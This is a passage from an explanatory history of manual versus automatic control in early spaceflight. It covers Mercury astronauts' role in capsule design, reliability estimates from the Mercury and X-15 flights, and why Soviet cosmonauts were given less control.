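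The study gives four reasons why the astronauts were able to do this. Their job was vaguely defined, only military test pilots could hold it, they were assertive and used to questioning designs, and they were famous.

Warren-Findley likewise reports that the first astronauts had no formal job description, because nobody in research and development expected there to be a job for them. Eisenhower's decision to select only test pilots probably also helped the astronauts, because NASA could not easily threaten to replace a stubborn one with someone from a more compliant profession. The evidence that the astronauts were assertive comes largely from their own accounts, though Slayton's speech suggests that they were not exaggerating.

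The seven astronauts became famous early. In August 1959, with NASA's encouragement, they sold their personal stories to the publisher of *Life* for $500,000, to be split equally. Micelotta and colleagues argue that publicity made the astronauts' concerns hard for managers to dismiss. But their examples, such as city parades and renamed roads, date from 1961 and 1962, when the redesign was largely over, and the researchers describe no meeting in which publicity changed a manager's mind.

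Fame also made the astronauts look more influential than they were. In 1963 they received the Collier Trophy, an aviation award that had usually gone to designers and engineers. Warren-Findley finds this odd because, inside NASA, the astronauts appeared to have had relatively little to do with developing the programme. She also quotes the historian Michael Smith, who compared their function in flight to "a rather elaborate hood ornament".

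The official history describes the astronauts gaining influence through more routine work. Each was expected to spend six hours a week on a technical specialty and report back to the others. Grissom worked on controls, Shepard on recovery, John Glenn on the cockpit layout, Scott Carpenter on communications and navigation, and Schirra on life support and the pressure suit. Cooper and Slayton dealt with the makers of the Redstone and the Atlas. *Seven Astronauts-In-Training* treats the astronauts' effect on the design as less important than how these assignments kept all seven informed.

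Engineers also consulted the astronauts about the pressure suit, where nobody's rank was at stake. Whatever the astronauts' fame, there was a practical reason to ask them, since they had to wear it. Schirra found that early versions pressed painfully and restricted his movement, and the suits stretched out of shape each time someone wore them under pressure. According to *Machine-Rating the Men*, a committee from NASA, McDonnell, the Navy and the suit's manufacturer settled the main features in March 1960, and the astronauts essentially agreed to the result after a "gripe session" in May.

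### The engineers missing from the evidence

NASA's Johnson Space Center has an oral history collection covering nearly 400 staff, from which Micelotta and colleagues chose only the interviews with astronauts. Those interviews suit a study of how astronauts saw themselves, but they are a poor basis for explaining why engineers agreed to change a design. Some of the astronauts were also far removed from the events. For example, a line about the first astronauts wanting a chance to fly comes from a 2015 interview with Tom Stafford, who joined in September 1962, when most of the Mercury flights were over.

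The researchers knew that people flatter themselves in memoirs, so they checked the memoirs against other sources. But NASA published one of those sources, the staff newspaper, and the astronauts and their wives had final approval over what another, *Life*, printed about them, as Warren-Findley points out. A story in *Life* that agrees with an astronaut's memoir is therefore only weak confirmation of it.

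The study also makes the astronaut's role in NASA's original plan sound more passive than it was. It quotes a 1961 statement as evidence that the agency did not expect astronauts to pilot the capsule. The statement said the astronaut was to aid reliability and have, where feasible, "a backup and override function" for all the major systems. This was a supporting role, but it would have given the astronaut much more control than a passenger has.

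Many engineers at NASA and McDonnell also wanted an active astronaut, as the arguments of 1959 showed. They had their own technical reasons and might have made several of the same changes without the astronauts' urging.

Flight controllers and guidance engineers competed with the astronauts over who or what would control the capsule, although no other occupation was trying to take the astronauts' seats. Abbott's theory applies to this dispute because it covers control of tasks, such as pointing the capsule, as well as entry to jobs. Identity explains well why the astronauts wanted to fly and kept asking, but it explains less well why the engineers agreed.

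### Slayton and the choice of crews

The astronauts' identity as test pilots influenced the choice of people more than the design of machines. After NASA's doctors grounded Slayton, he took charge of the astronaut office. According to Cappellaro (2026), in *From the Moon to AI, astronauts shed light on emerging professions*, he had power for years over the selection of new astronauts and over who flew which mission.

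The Mercury astronauts controlled the selection of the next two groups, in 1962 and 1963. The newcomers had more engineering education, which the two-person Gemini and three-person Apollo spacecraft required, but nearly all were also test pilots or military fliers. They accepted what they called the "pecking order", which ranked astronauts by how early they had joined. Slayton wrote in his memoir that he counted on test pilots for the harder early jobs, such as flying the Apollo command module alone, and expected to use the "more engineering and research guys" on development. This policy had a practical reason, since a man alone in orbit around the Moon had nobody on board to help him, but it also kept the best flying jobs for people like Slayton.

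Scientists had a harder time. The National Academy of Sciences pressed NASA to recruit them, and NASA took six in 1965 and eleven more in 1967. Those who could not already fly jets had to spend about a year learning. Brian O'Leary, an astronomer in the 1967 group, had hoped to avoid this. He recalled, in a passage quoted by the National Space Society, that the academy had promised flight training only "where appropriate" in its leaflet. Slayton told members of O'Leary's group that there was useful work for them, but warned them, "don't fool yourself into thinking you're going to be space flyers". O'Leary resigned in 1968, and Slayton later wrote that he never considered O'Leary an astronaut.

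The memoirs and interviews are more convincing on how the pilots treated the scientists than on the capsule's design, because people on opposite sides tell much the same story. Edward Gibson, a solar physicist from the 1965 group, said he had felt like an imposter and met "cool hostility" from the pilots. The pilots' own books admit that they resented the scientists. The flying requirement came partly from prejudice, but it also had a practical purpose. Harrison Schmitt, a geologist in the same group, accepted that everyone in an Apollo spacecraft had to be able to work as a pilot. Congress was also cutting NASA's budget by 1970, which left fewer flights for anyone.

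Schmitt was the only one of the seventeen scientists to fly on Apollo, and his official title when he walked on the Moon in December 1972 was lunar module pilot. Three of the scientists selected in 1965 flew to the Skylab space station in 1973, and none of the eleven selected in 1967 flew before the Space Shuttle. Cappellaro sees the old ranking in today's titles, under which scientists fly as mission specialists and not as commanders or pilots.

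## Did manual control make Mercury safer?

Nobody had flown in space when engineers and pilots argued over the astronaut's role in 1959, so any reliability figures had to be calculated. McDonnell presented its goals for a 28-hour Mercury flight at a reliability symposium that August. For each phase, it gave the probability that the mission would go as planned and the probability that the astronaut would survive. *Man-Rating the Machines* reproduces the figures.

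| Phase | Mission succeeds | Astronaut survives |
|---|---|---|
| Boost | 0.7917 | 0.9963 |
| Orbit | 0.9890 | 0.9999 |
| Retrograde (braking) | 0.9946 | 0.9946 |
| Re-entry | 0.9992 | 0.9992 |
| Overall, as McDonnell stated it | 0.7781 | 0.9914 |

A mission succeeds only if every phase does, so the overall figure for missions is the product of the four above it: 0.7917 × 0.9890 × 0.9946 × 0.9992 = 0.7781. The overall survival figure, 0.9914, is slightly higher than the product of the survival figures for each phase, which is about 0.990. This is probably because an astronaut who escapes from a failing rocket does not go through the later phases. Counting those escapes separately gives about 0.9913, and rounding could account for the remaining difference.

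McDonnell expected about 21 launches in 100 to fail, but fewer than four in 1,000 to kill the astronaut. The escape system, which was mainly automatic, would therefore have to save him in about 98 of every 100 failed launches. In orbit, most failures would only bring him home early. For braking, the chances of failure and death were the same, because an astronaut whose retrorockets failed had no other way down. On McDonnell's figures, braking carried more than half of the risk to his life, so manual control could help most there.

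The calculation assumed that "the reliability of the crew is one (1.0)". Under that assumption, extra controls could only help the astronaut, so the calculation could not show whether they might also do harm.

Many engineers distrusted the exercise. John French, who began the Space Task Group's reliability studies, thought such tables might fool people into believing that the third decimal place meant something. But the engineers needed some way to reason about failure. By one estimate the capsule had more than 40,000 critical parts. If all of them had to work, a 99 per cent chance of success would require each part to fail no more than about once in four million flights. Nobody could build parts that good, so the designers needed backups, and the astronaut was one of them.

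*From Development into Qualification*, another chapter of NASA's Mercury history, describes how the dispute peaked in 1960. Nicholas Golovin, a mathematician at NASA Headquarters, wanted to define failure for the whole system and work back to the parts. Robert Gilruth and many of his engineers considered this a waste of effort. That June, Headquarters gave McDonnell a separate contract, worth about $56,000, for a reliability study. Golovin's colleagues later extended the study to cover the astronaut's tasks and performance.

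### When a pilot reduces the risk

A simple formula shows what McDonnell's assumption left out. Let p be the chance that the automatic system would lose the flight if left alone. Let c be the chance that the pilot rescues a flight the automatic system would have lost, and e the chance that he spoils one it would have completed. With a pilot who can intervene, the chance of losing the flight is:

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)e

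The first part covers the failures he does not manage to correct, and the second covers the harm he does himself.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the pilot rescues 80 per cent of failing flights (c = 0.8) and loses 2 per cent of those that would otherwise have succeeded (e = 0.02). If the automatic system fails on one flight in ten, he cuts the risk of loss from 0.10 to 0.038. If it fails on only one flight in 100, he raises the risk from 0.01 to about 0.022. He makes the capsule safer only when the system's failure rate, p, is above e/(c + e), which here is about 0.024, or one failure in 41 flights.

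Neither McDonnell nor John Pierce had measured e. McDonnell had in effect treated it as zero, while Pierce's remark about a skilled pilot with itching hands implied that it was large.

The designers could influence both c and e. The check on the capsule's angles before braking protected against a careless astronaut as well as a faulty machine. The bypass switch raised the astronaut's chance of rescuing a flight when the check itself was wrong, but also let him fire the rockets in the wrong direction.

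The answer also depends on what counts as a loss. Compared with automatic control, manual control may make a capsule more likely to miss the landing area but the pilot less likely to die in orbit.

### Boynton's six flights

Boynton reviewed all six Mercury flights that reached orbit between 1961 and 1963, two without astronauts and four with them. For each serious fault, he described what the pilot did, or could have done, and what would probably have happened otherwise. He left out the suborbital flights because they were too short for most failures to matter.

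| Flight | Main fault | Pilot's action | Likely result without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury-Atlas 4, September 1961, no crew | Two small thrusters and a gyroscope circuit failed | Could have steered by hand | Safe after its one planned orbit, but too little fuel for three |
| Mercury-Atlas 5, November 1961, chimpanzee | One small thruster failed | Could have steered by hand | Controllers ended the flight after two of three orbits |
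| Mercury-Atlas 6, February 1962, John Glenn | Four small thrusters failed, and a switch gave a false warning about the heat shield | Steered by hand and kept the retrorocket pack on | An early return |
| Mercury-Atlas 7, May 1962, Scott Carpenter | A horizon scanner gave false readings | Aimed the capsule and fired the rockets by hand | A landing about 50 nautical miles too far on, or no firing at all |
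| Mercury-Atlas 8, October 1962, Walter Schirra | A cooling valve was partly blocked | Adjusted the valve | An early return because of heat |
| Mercury-Atlas 9, May 1963, Gordon Cooper | Short circuits disabled automatic control | Aimed, fired and re-entered by hand | No firing |

The first three flights had much the same problem. The automatic system normally made fine corrections with one-pound thrusters. When one of these failed, the capsule drifted past its limits and set off the much stronger thrusters, which used a lot of fuel. The system could still point the capsule, but not for three full orbits. A pilot could avoid the problem by steering gently or by using the separate manual fuel supply, as Glenn did.

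On these flights, pilots mainly helped to finish the mission. The chimpanzee Enos came home safely because controllers ended his flight while the capsule still had enough fuel to point the right way for braking. A human pilot could have stayed up for the third orbit, but he would not obviously have been safer than Enos.

Glenn's other intervention was a precaution. A faulty switch indicated that the heat shield might have come loose. The automatic sequence would normally have discarded the spent retrorocket pack, which sat over the shield, before re-entry. Controllers on the ground, who supplied most of the judgment, had Glenn override this step so that the pack would hold the shield in place until air pressure could. The shield was secure, and Boynton concluded that the capsule would have survived with or without the override. If the warning had been true, the override would have saved Glenn's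 life.

A small stabilising parachute also opened early on Glenn's flight, and tests never established why. Heat could have damaged it if it had opened too high. On later flights, NASA had the astronaut release the parachute instead of relying on the automatic pressure sensor.

Schirra's case is weak evidence on whether a person makes a spacecraft safer, because the fault was in the cooling of his pressure suit, which an empty capsule would not have needed. Boynton accepted that an automatic valve, or one controlled from the ground, would also have fixed the temperature. Having Schirra do it let NASA leave out that equipment and its weight.

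### Carpenter's long landing

On Carpenter's flight, the scanner that measured how far the capsule's nose tilted up or down gave readings that were wrong by varying amounts. The flight plan was so full that neither he nor ground controllers clearly recognised the fault until late. According to AmericaSpace's *Pretty Good Oscillations* (2022), Carpenter turned the capsule sideways to get a better view with a photometer, which measures light, only minutes before braking. As he passed over Hawaii, controllers told him to turn it back, switch to automatic control and start his checklists. About six minutes before braking, he reported that the automatic system was not working properly.

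He then had to aim the capsule by hand. His pitch indicator was misleading because the scanner's error had spread to the gyroscopes that drove it, so he judged pitch and roll through the window and read yaw, the capsule's angle to left or right, from the panel. During the countdown he checked the automatic system once more, noticed a large pitch error and corrected it quickly, but in doing so he swung the capsule sideways.

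When the rockets fired, the capsule was about 27 degrees off in yaw. At that angle the rockets lose about 11 per cent of their braking force, since the cosine of 27 degrees is 0.89. Carpenter saw the error on his indicator and corrected it before the rockets burned out, and his average errors in pitch and roll were close to zero. Boynton thought the slow correction was understandable, because yaw is the hardest angle to judge through the window and Carpenter spent much of his time looking out of it.

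The rockets also fired three seconds late, which added about 15 miles at orbital speed. In American Heritage's account, controllers told Carpenter to bypass the check on angles, and Alan Shepard, at a ground station in California, gave the order to fire. The capsule landed about 250 nautical miles beyond its target. AmericaSpace attributes about 175 miles of this to the yaw error and about 75 to the late firing and weaker thrust than planned. By these figures, the weak thrust added about 60 miles, regardless of Carpenter's aim.

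Boynton also estimated that if the automatic system had fired the rockets, only the pitch would have been wrong, and the capsule would have landed about 50 nautical miles past the target. He made this estimate "in the absence of other complications", so it probably leaves out the weak rockets. If so, an automatic landing would have missed by about 110 miles, still less than half of Carpenter's error.

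But the automatic system might not have fired the retrorockets at all. Its check used the same false readings, and because the scanner's error kept changing, nobody could tell whether those readings would ever have fallen within the limits. A radio command from the ground had to pass the same check. Only Carpenter could bypass it, and if he hadn't, the capsule might have stayed in orbit until his oxygen and power ran out.

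In the summary of his paper, Boynton wrote that the landing error would "undoubtedly" have been much greater without Carpenter. That would be true if the rockets had fired very late, but it contradicts his own estimate of a landing 50 miles from the target if they had fired on time.

Within a few minutes, Carpenter provided an example of c and an example of e. He may well have landed farther from the ships than the machine would have, but he removed a danger to his life that nothing else could remove, and the long wait in the Atlantic mattered little by comparison. Burgess writes in *Aurora 7*, a book about the flight, that powerful figures at NASA later derided Carpenter's performance.

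### Cooper's manual re-entry

Cooper's flight is the clearest case of a pilot saving a Mercury mission and probably his own life. NASA planned up to 22 orbits, and the first 18 went almost exactly to plan. On the nineteenth, a light that signaled the start of re-entry came on while Cooper was still in orbit. It was meant to come on when drag from the atmosphere first reached a twentieth of the force of gravity. If the control system had registered the same signal, it would have switched to re-entry mode and no longer been able to aim the capsule for braking.

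Then the supply of alternating current failed. The main inverter, which converted the batteries' direct current, shut down, and so did the standby that automatically replaced it. Cooper lost the rest of his automatic control and the instruments that showed the capsule's angles. He lined up the capsule, fired the rockets and controlled re-entry by hand. He landed about four miles from the main recovery ship, much closer than Carpenter had come with most of his instruments working.

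Engineers later found that moisture in the automatic system's electronics had caused short circuits, which closed a relay, produced the false signal and overloaded the power supply. The standby inverter did not protect against this because it fed the same faulty circuits, but Cooper's manual controls did not depend on those circuits.

Boynton concluded that without those controls, the capsule would never have reached the correct angle, the sequence would not have fired the rockets, and Cooper would have been stranded. *The Pilot's Role in Manned Space Flight* (North, 1982) also lists Cooper's manual braking and re-entry among the cases where an in-flight failure required a pilot.

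Even Cooper's flight is uncertain evidence that manual control made Mercury safer. If the moisture came from his breath or his life-support equipment, an empty capsule might have stayed dry. Manual control also helped make possible the long flight on which Cooper needed it. The flight was far longer than the three orbits for which McDonnell had designed the capsule, and NASA could attempt it partly because Carpenter and Schirra had shown that a pilot could save fuel and power by letting the capsule drift with its controls off, and then line it up again.

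### How much the Mercury record can prove

Of the six flights Boynton discussed, only Cooper's would almost certainly have ended in the pilot's death without manual control, though Carpenter's might have too. On the others, the pilot extended the mission, managed his own life support or took a precaution that turned out to be unnecessary. Manual control probably made Mercury safer, but most of what Boynton credited to pilots was mission success.

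Six flights are also too few to estimate how often the automatic system would have stranded an astronaut. Counting only Cooper's flight, the rate is one in six, with a standard 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.4 to 64 per cent. That range includes the break-even point of 2.4 per cent in the illustration above. The calculation also treats the six flights as equally risky, though Cooper's lasted about 34 hours and the first only one orbit.

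For the two uncrewed flights, Boynton had to estimate how a pilot would have performed. He assumed "proper manual control", which excludes mistakes that real astronauts sometimes made, such as misreading an instrument or wasting fuel. Glenn handled similar faults successfully, which makes the assumption plausible but doesn't show that every pilot would have done so.

Boynton worked at NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston. When he presented his paper, NASA was already building the Gemini and Apollo spacecraft with manual control as the main or only mode for many systems, so he had reason to present the Mercury experience as support for that choice. His summary table lists what pilots did, or would have done, about each critical fault, but has no column for their mistakes. Carpenter's entry records that he bypassed the check and fired the rockets, but omits his yaw error. Boynton did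 not hide the evidence against his conclusion, however. In the body of the paper, he reports the error in detail and notes that an automatic system might have made a better landing.

The repeated thruster failures can also be read as evidence that a pilot was useful because the capsule's small thrusters were unreliable, and that better thrusters would have removed much of the need for him. Boynton himself argued against full automation because, with the technology of 1964, matching the pilot's abilities would add too much weight and complexity. That argument could stop being true as technology improved.

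### A larger sample from the X-15

The X-15 rocket plane had flown far more often than Mercury, and its engineers tried to count both the losses the pilot prevented and those he caused. A B-52 bomber carried the X-15 up and released it, and the pilot flew it under rocket power before gliding down to a dry lake bed. Robert Nagel of the Air Force Flight Test Center analysed its first 76 flights in a paper in NASA's *Research-Airplane-Committee Report on Conference on the Progress of the X-15 Project* (1961). The B-52 released the X-15 on 44 of these flights, another 30 ended early with the two aircraft still attached, and two were planned without a release.

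Nagel went through pilots' reports, failure records and engineers' notebooks, and asked how each problem would have turned out without the pilot, without the backup equipment, or without either. Backup equipment meant duplicate systems, emergency devices and parts that failed safely. He gave an incident only fractional weight when the answer involved a lot of guesswork.

| X-15 configuration | Successful missions out of 44 | Aircraft lost after release |
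|---|---|---|
| Pilot and backups (actual record) | 43 | 0 |
| Pilot only | 24 | 14 |
| Backups only | 20 | 18 |
| Neither | 19 | 19 |

Most of the benefit came from the combination. With neither a pilot nor backups, 19 aircraft would have crashed. A pilot alone would have saved five of these and backups alone only one, while the other 13 needed both. (Six of the 19 flights would probably have ended before release in any case, which reduces the net number of crashes to 13.)

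Hoey explained why in *X-15 Contributions to the X-30*, a later summary of the study, which had by then grown to 47 flights. A pilot is of little use in an aircraft without backups because he has nothing to turn to when something fails. Without a pilot, the backups themselves are of little use, since designers have to decide in advance which failures the automatic switching will recognise. Hoey pointed out that few designers would have planned for the nose wheel to come down by accident at four and a half times the speed of sound.

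Cooper's flight fits this explanation well. The designers had expected an inverter failure, so they made the switch to a second inverter automatic, but switching could not fix a short circuit further along. Cooper could deal with the short circuit only because the capsule had separate manual controls.

Nagel's analysis was less favorable to the pilot than Boynton's. He assumed that the automatic pilot replacing the human one would never break down, and he gave no credit for a pilot's observations. He also found that, of the 30 flights that ended early, 16 did so at least partly because of pilots or backups, though on ten of those 16 another problem would have spoiled or prevented the mission anyway. Between pilots and backups, only backups were involved in 11 of the 16, and only pilots in three. The X-15's protective equipment thus caused something like the "nuisance aborts" that worried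 the Space Task Group.

His method still favoured the pilot in one important way. He took an aircraft that engineers had designed around a pilot, replaced the pilot with a fairly simple automatic system and changed nothing else. Engineers designing an uncrewed X-15 from the start would probably have made many other changes.

In a parallel study, Boeing took 60 flights of its Bomarc, an uncrewed anti-aircraft missile, and estimated how they would have gone with a pilot and backups. The estimated success rate rose from 43 per cent to 97 per cent. The X-15's actual rate was 98 per cent, and Nagel estimated that it would have been 43 per cent with neither pilot nor backups. Nagel called the two studies independent and thought their agreement supported the method. But Hoey reported that the two teams had worked out the ground rules together, so some of the agreement could come from shared assumptions.

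Even if Nagel's numbers are only roughly right, the X-15 was far above any plausible break-even point. With backups but no pilot, it would have crashed on 18 of 44 flights, which makes p about 0.41, and almost any competent pilot would improve on that. Both the X-15 and Mercury were new machines whose builders were still learning how they failed, so their records are a poor guide to how much a pilot adds once the automation has matured.

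The X-15 programme later produced better evidence of human error. Wilson and Gaffney (1964), in *Man's Reliability in the X-15 Aerospace System*, estimated that unplanned actions by pilots had nearly doubled the number of completed flights. They also found that errors by the launch team, which included the pilot, had caused 13 missions to fail. They put the reliability of the people in the system at 0.84, whereas McDonnell had assumed 1.0 for Mercury's crew. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, since Wilson and Gaffney included maintenance and launch crews, but their figure was based on a record of actual flights.

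The X-15's only fatal accident shows how hard it can be to decide which errors are the pilot's. On 15 November 1967 Michael Adams lost control at the start of re-entry, and the aircraft broke up. Investigators at the time thought he had probably confused two indicators and let the aircraft turn sideways, which would mean that the pilot spoiled a flight the machine could have completed. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) reopened the case for NASA, partly because the aircraft had an adaptive control system, which adjusted its own responses as flight conditions changed. A later paper by Orr, Statler and Barshi traced the loss to failures of electrical power, flight controls and instruments that had affected Adams's decisions, and to oversights in the design of the displays and controls he was using. On this account, the machine failed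 first and made the pilot less able to save it.

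## Why did Soviet cosmonauts get less control?

Vostok, the one-person spacecraft that carried Yuri Gagarin into orbit on 12 April 1961, had four switches and 35 indicators on its control panel. Mercury had 56 switches and 76 indicators. Gerovitch compares these counts in *Human-Machine Issues in the Soviet Space Program*. Both spacecraft were fully automatic and first flew without people, but a cosmonaut had about half as many indicators as an astronaut and only a fourteenth as many switches.

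In an emergency, a cosmonaut could bring himself home by manually turning the spacecraft to the right angle for braking and firing the braking rocket. A Mercury astronaut could also separate his capsule from its booster, set off the escape system and replace a failed main parachute with the reserve, none of which a cosmonaut could do.

### The lock on Gagarin's controls

Gagarin's spacecraft had a lock on its manual orientation system. At a meeting of Communist Party leaders nine days before the launch, Nikita Khrushchev asked whether a cosmonaut could work and stay mentally stable in orbit. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer whose bureau built Vostok, had to give his personal assurance that one could. His engineers shared the worry, and fitted a digital lock so that a cosmonaut who lost his mind could not do accidental damage. They debated whether to tell Gagarin the combination or radio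 it to him in an emergency, then put it in a sealed envelope on board. According to the Daily Herald, they reasoned that anyone able to enter the code must be sane enough to operate the ship.

The people closest to Gagarin did not follow this plan. The Moscow Times (2011) reports that Oleg Ivanovsky, who supervised Vostok's production, whispered the code, 1-2-5, to Gagarin while taking him to the capsule. Gagarin smiled and said his instructor had already told him. Ivanovsky and the instructor apparently thought the delay from opening an envelope was a greater danger than a cosmonaut going mad.

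Boris Raushenbakh, whose department designed Vostok's orientation controls, thought that manual control should also reassure the cosmonaut, who had to be convinced that if the ground equipment and the automatic system both failed, he "would be able to ensure his safety himself". Manual control backed up the automatic system and gave more choice about when to descend, but Gerovitch considers psychological support its most important purpose. The cosmonaut Vladimir Shatalov later wrote in *Human Being and Computer* (1986) that manual control made a spacecraft more reliable and also raised the crew's confidence. Vostok's controls were therefore partly symbolic, though it was odd to lock controls that were meant to reassure the cosmonaut.

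Gagarin's flight showed the value and the limits of his two manual functions. The Space Review's *Declassified documents offer a new perspective on Yuri Gagarin's flight* reports that a faulty valve put him in an orbit that reached 327 kilometres instead of 230. Without braking, the ship would have taken about 30 days to fall back to Earth, and its supplies could last ten at most. If the automatic command to brake had failed, manual control could have saved his life. The command worked, but the engine stopped a second early, and the ship began to spin. The equipment module should then have come away from his capsule within seconds, but it stayed attached for about ten minutes, and neither of his manual functions could separate it.

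### Heavier rockets, missile engineers and worried doctors

Spacecraft designers usually explain Vostok's automation by its weight. It weighed 4.5 tons in orbit, while Mercury weighed less than two. Valentina Ponomareva trained in the first group of women cosmonauts but never flew, and later became a historian of the programme. In *The Human Factor in Space Exploration* (1998), she set out the designers' argument that Vostok could carry duplicates of nearly every vital system except the braking engine, which made it reliable enough to fly itself. Mercury had room to duplicate only some parts, so its designers used the astronaut as a backup.

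Gerovitch objects that this explains only why the Americans needed manual controls. It assumes that designers with weight to spare would use it for more automatic equipment rather than better manual controls. Soviet designers admitted that they installed duplicates because the equipment they received was so unreliable. Mercury's successor, Gemini, weighed almost a ton less than Vostok but carried a rendezvous radar and a digital computer.

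But weight probably mattered more than this objection suggests. When Soviet designers later planned a Moon lander about a third the weight of the American one, they had to give the cosmonaut many more tasks to save weight.

Cosmonauts preferred to blame the designers' backgrounds for their limited control, but designers' views on automation did not always match their backgrounds. According to Ponomareva, American spacecraft grew out of aviation, which trusted pilots, while Soviet spacecraft grew out of artillery and rocketry, whose specialists had never dealt with a person on board. But Korolev had designed and flown gliders before he worked on rockets, and two of his leading deputies had been prominent aircraft designers. In a 1963 discussion of how to explore the Moon, one of them, Pavel Tsybin, argued for automatic spacecraft, while the rocket designer Mikhail Tikhonravov argued for piloted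 ones. Tikhonravov had also wanted Vostok's controls to be completely manual.

Aviation specialists built Vostok's hand controller, with the movements for yaw and roll the other way round from an aircraft's because a cosmonaut sat differently from an aircraft pilot. When Ponomareva noticed the difference during her training, fellow cosmonauts told her, wrongly, that "artillerymen" had built the controller. These examples show that not all the designers were missile engineers with no feeling for pilots. Missile work could still have influenced the bureau, since a few individuals can disagree with the habits of their organisation.

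The third common explanation is that Soviet doctors doubted whether a person could function in orbit. They did study the question, but Gerovitch's evidence shows that they did not push for automation. The leading physician, Vladimir Yazdovskii, wanted Gagarin to have more to do, while Korolev wanted him only to look at the equipment and touch nothing. In the end Gagarin checked equipment before launch, kept a journal and reported by radio, which the doctors thought would distract him from any fear. Khrushchev and the engineers did worry about how a person would perform, and their worry led to the lock.

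### A reconnaissance satellite with a man in it

Gerovitch uses more recently published material to offer another explanation, that Vostok also had to serve as a spy satellite. Korolev's organisation, Experimental Design Bureau No. 1, mainly built ballistic missiles, and its main customers were the armed forces. In November 1958 the leading designers discussed three proposals: an automatic reconnaissance satellite, a piloted craft for a short ballistic flight, and a piloted craft for orbit. The satellite's supporters stressed its importance for defence. Konstantin Feoktistov, who led the group behind the orbital craft, responded with what he called a "tactical maneuver", promising that his ship could also fly without a pilot as a reconnaissance satellite and bring back the whole camera set instead of a small container of film.

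Feoktistov recalled in his memoirs that he submitted the proposal as if it were for an automatic satellite. Some officials noticed that it included voice radio equipment and asked whether the cameras were going to talk over it. But a declassified letter suggests that the piloted version was not much of a secret. Two months before the designers' meeting, in *Letter, Sergei Korolev to Comrade K.N. Rudnev*, Korolev (1958) had openly proposed a reconnaissance satellite in two versions, one fully automated and one "with a man on board". Feoktistov may have hidden the cosmonaut from other officials, or he may have embellished the story over the years.

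The documents do support the larger point about military use. Siddiqi notes in *Declassified Sources on Gagarin* that the government decree of 22 May 1959 approved Vostok as a reconnaissance satellite, and that Korolev made sure a slightly modified version could carry a person. A spy satellite has no crew, so it has to do everything automatically. Raushenbakh's department finished the automatic control system by early 1960 and only then started on manual control. Gerovitch concludes that what needs explaining is why Vostok had manual controls at all.

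Military use explains well why Vostok was completely automated. It explains less well why Vostok had so few manual controls, because Mercury also had to be able to fly without a person and still had 56 switches. A better explanation is that American astronauts had more power than cosmonauts to ask for manual controls.

### The design bureau and the Air Force

The Soviet Union had no agency like NASA, which managed both Mercury's engineers and its astronauts. Korolev's bureau designed the spacecraft, the Air Force selected and trained the cosmonauts, and various ministries, military bodies and academic institutes did the rest of the work. Korolev also influenced crew selection and flight control, but the cosmonauts had very little say in his designs. They complained that spacecraft designers, unlike aircraft designers, did not regularly consult experienced pilots.

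Soviet cosmonauts asked for manual control over the release of their backup parachute and were refused, according to Gerovitch's *Construction of the Soviet Cosmonaut*, a short piece for the website Serious Science. American astronauts asked for the same control over their capsule's backup parachute and got it. Gerovitch writes that the Soviet engineers thought of a spacecraft as a system of unreliable components, including the cosmonaut.

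The cosmonauts also had less standing than the astronauts. Siddiqi writes that the Air Force tested 206 pilots between October 1959 and April 1960 and chose 20. They were young fighter pilots with little engineering training and much less flying experience than the American test pilots. The state kept many of their names secret, while the Mercury astronauts were famous before any of them flew. Vostok's automatic control system was already finished by the time the Air Force had chosen its pilots, so the separation between the bureau and the Air Force better explains why the cosmonaut's role stayed small than why it was small to begin with.

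Each group took successful flights as support for its own view, so the flights did not settle the matter. Pilots on later Vostok flights tested the manual orientation system, and it worked. After two of these flights in August 1962, General Nikolai Kamanin, who oversaw cosmonaut training, wrote in his diary that the "central character" in space was man, not an automaton. The engineers mostly saw the same flights as proof that the automatic systems were reliable.

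### Engineers join the crews

Soyuz, the next generation of spacecraft, could carry two or three people and was meant to dock with other craft. Its designers gave the crew more manual functions than Vostok had, but wanted automatic control to remain the normal mode. Automatic control let them test the ship without a crew and reduced the training and qualifications cosmonauts needed. Some of the designers wanted to fly themselves, so they had a personal interest in keeping those requirements low.

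Korolev first suggested including engineers in crews in 1962, and Kamanin called it "a wild idea". A deputy defence minister said he wanted robust young men from the military, not "ninnies from civilian science". The engineers replied that a spacecraft was easier to control than an aircraft because there was always time to think. They also argued that nobody could write instructions for every possible fault, so a crew might need someone who had designed the equipment. Feoktistov drew up a chart comparing cosmonauts with pilots to show that piloting skills were unnecessary in space, but Kamanin drew the opposite conclusion from it.

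Korolev died in 1966, and that May his successor, Vasilii Mishin, set up the bureau's own department for training civilian "cosmonaut testers." When the Air Force defended its monopoly, Mishin threatened that only engineers and scientists would fly. The two sides settled on a typical crew of a military pilot as commander, a civilian engineer, and a researcher who could come from either side. Soviet pilots therefore lost part of their jurisdiction to the people who designed their controls, whereas the Mercury astronauts had never had to share their seats with another profession.

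Much of a Soyuz cosmonaut's work was now monitoring systems and dealing with faults, and designers preferred the term "spacecraft guidance operator" to "pilot". A department of the bureau planned the crew's actions to fit the logic of the automatic equipment. Specialists described the cosmonaut as a "living link" in the system and measured him in the same terms as the other links, such as reaction speed and bandwidth. The official training manual made repetition the main training method, and cosmonauts objected that this forced them "to work like an automaton".

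But engineers who became cosmonauts did not always share the designers' view of control. In April 1967 one of them, Oleg Makarov, gave Mishin a list of proposals, including one to give crews the right to take over when automatic systems failed. Makarov was trained as an engineer, but he also expected to be on board when something went wrong.

### What failed, and who took the blame

Several flights between 1965 and 1977 tested these views. Crews and automatic systems both failed at times, and officials did not always blame the actual cause.

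| Flight | What failed | Who acted | Who took the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voskhod 2, March 1965 | Automatic orientation before braking | The crew, on orders from the ground | Nobody, after a compromise |
| Soyuz 1, April 1967 | Several systems in orbit, then the parachute | The cosmonaut oriented the ship but could not release the parachute | The parachute system, which engineers modified |
| Soyuz 3, October 1968 | Manual docking | The cosmonaut | The cosmonaut, though the official wording was softer |
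| Soyuz 4 and 5, January 1969 | Nothing that prevented docking | The commander of Soyuz 4 docked by hand | Nobody |
| Soyuz 8, October 1969 | Automatic approach | The crew, after waiting for permission | The crew |
| Soyuz 15, August 1974 | Automatic approach | Ground control switched it off | The crew |
| Soyuz 25, October 1977 | Manual docking | The crew | The crew, in part |

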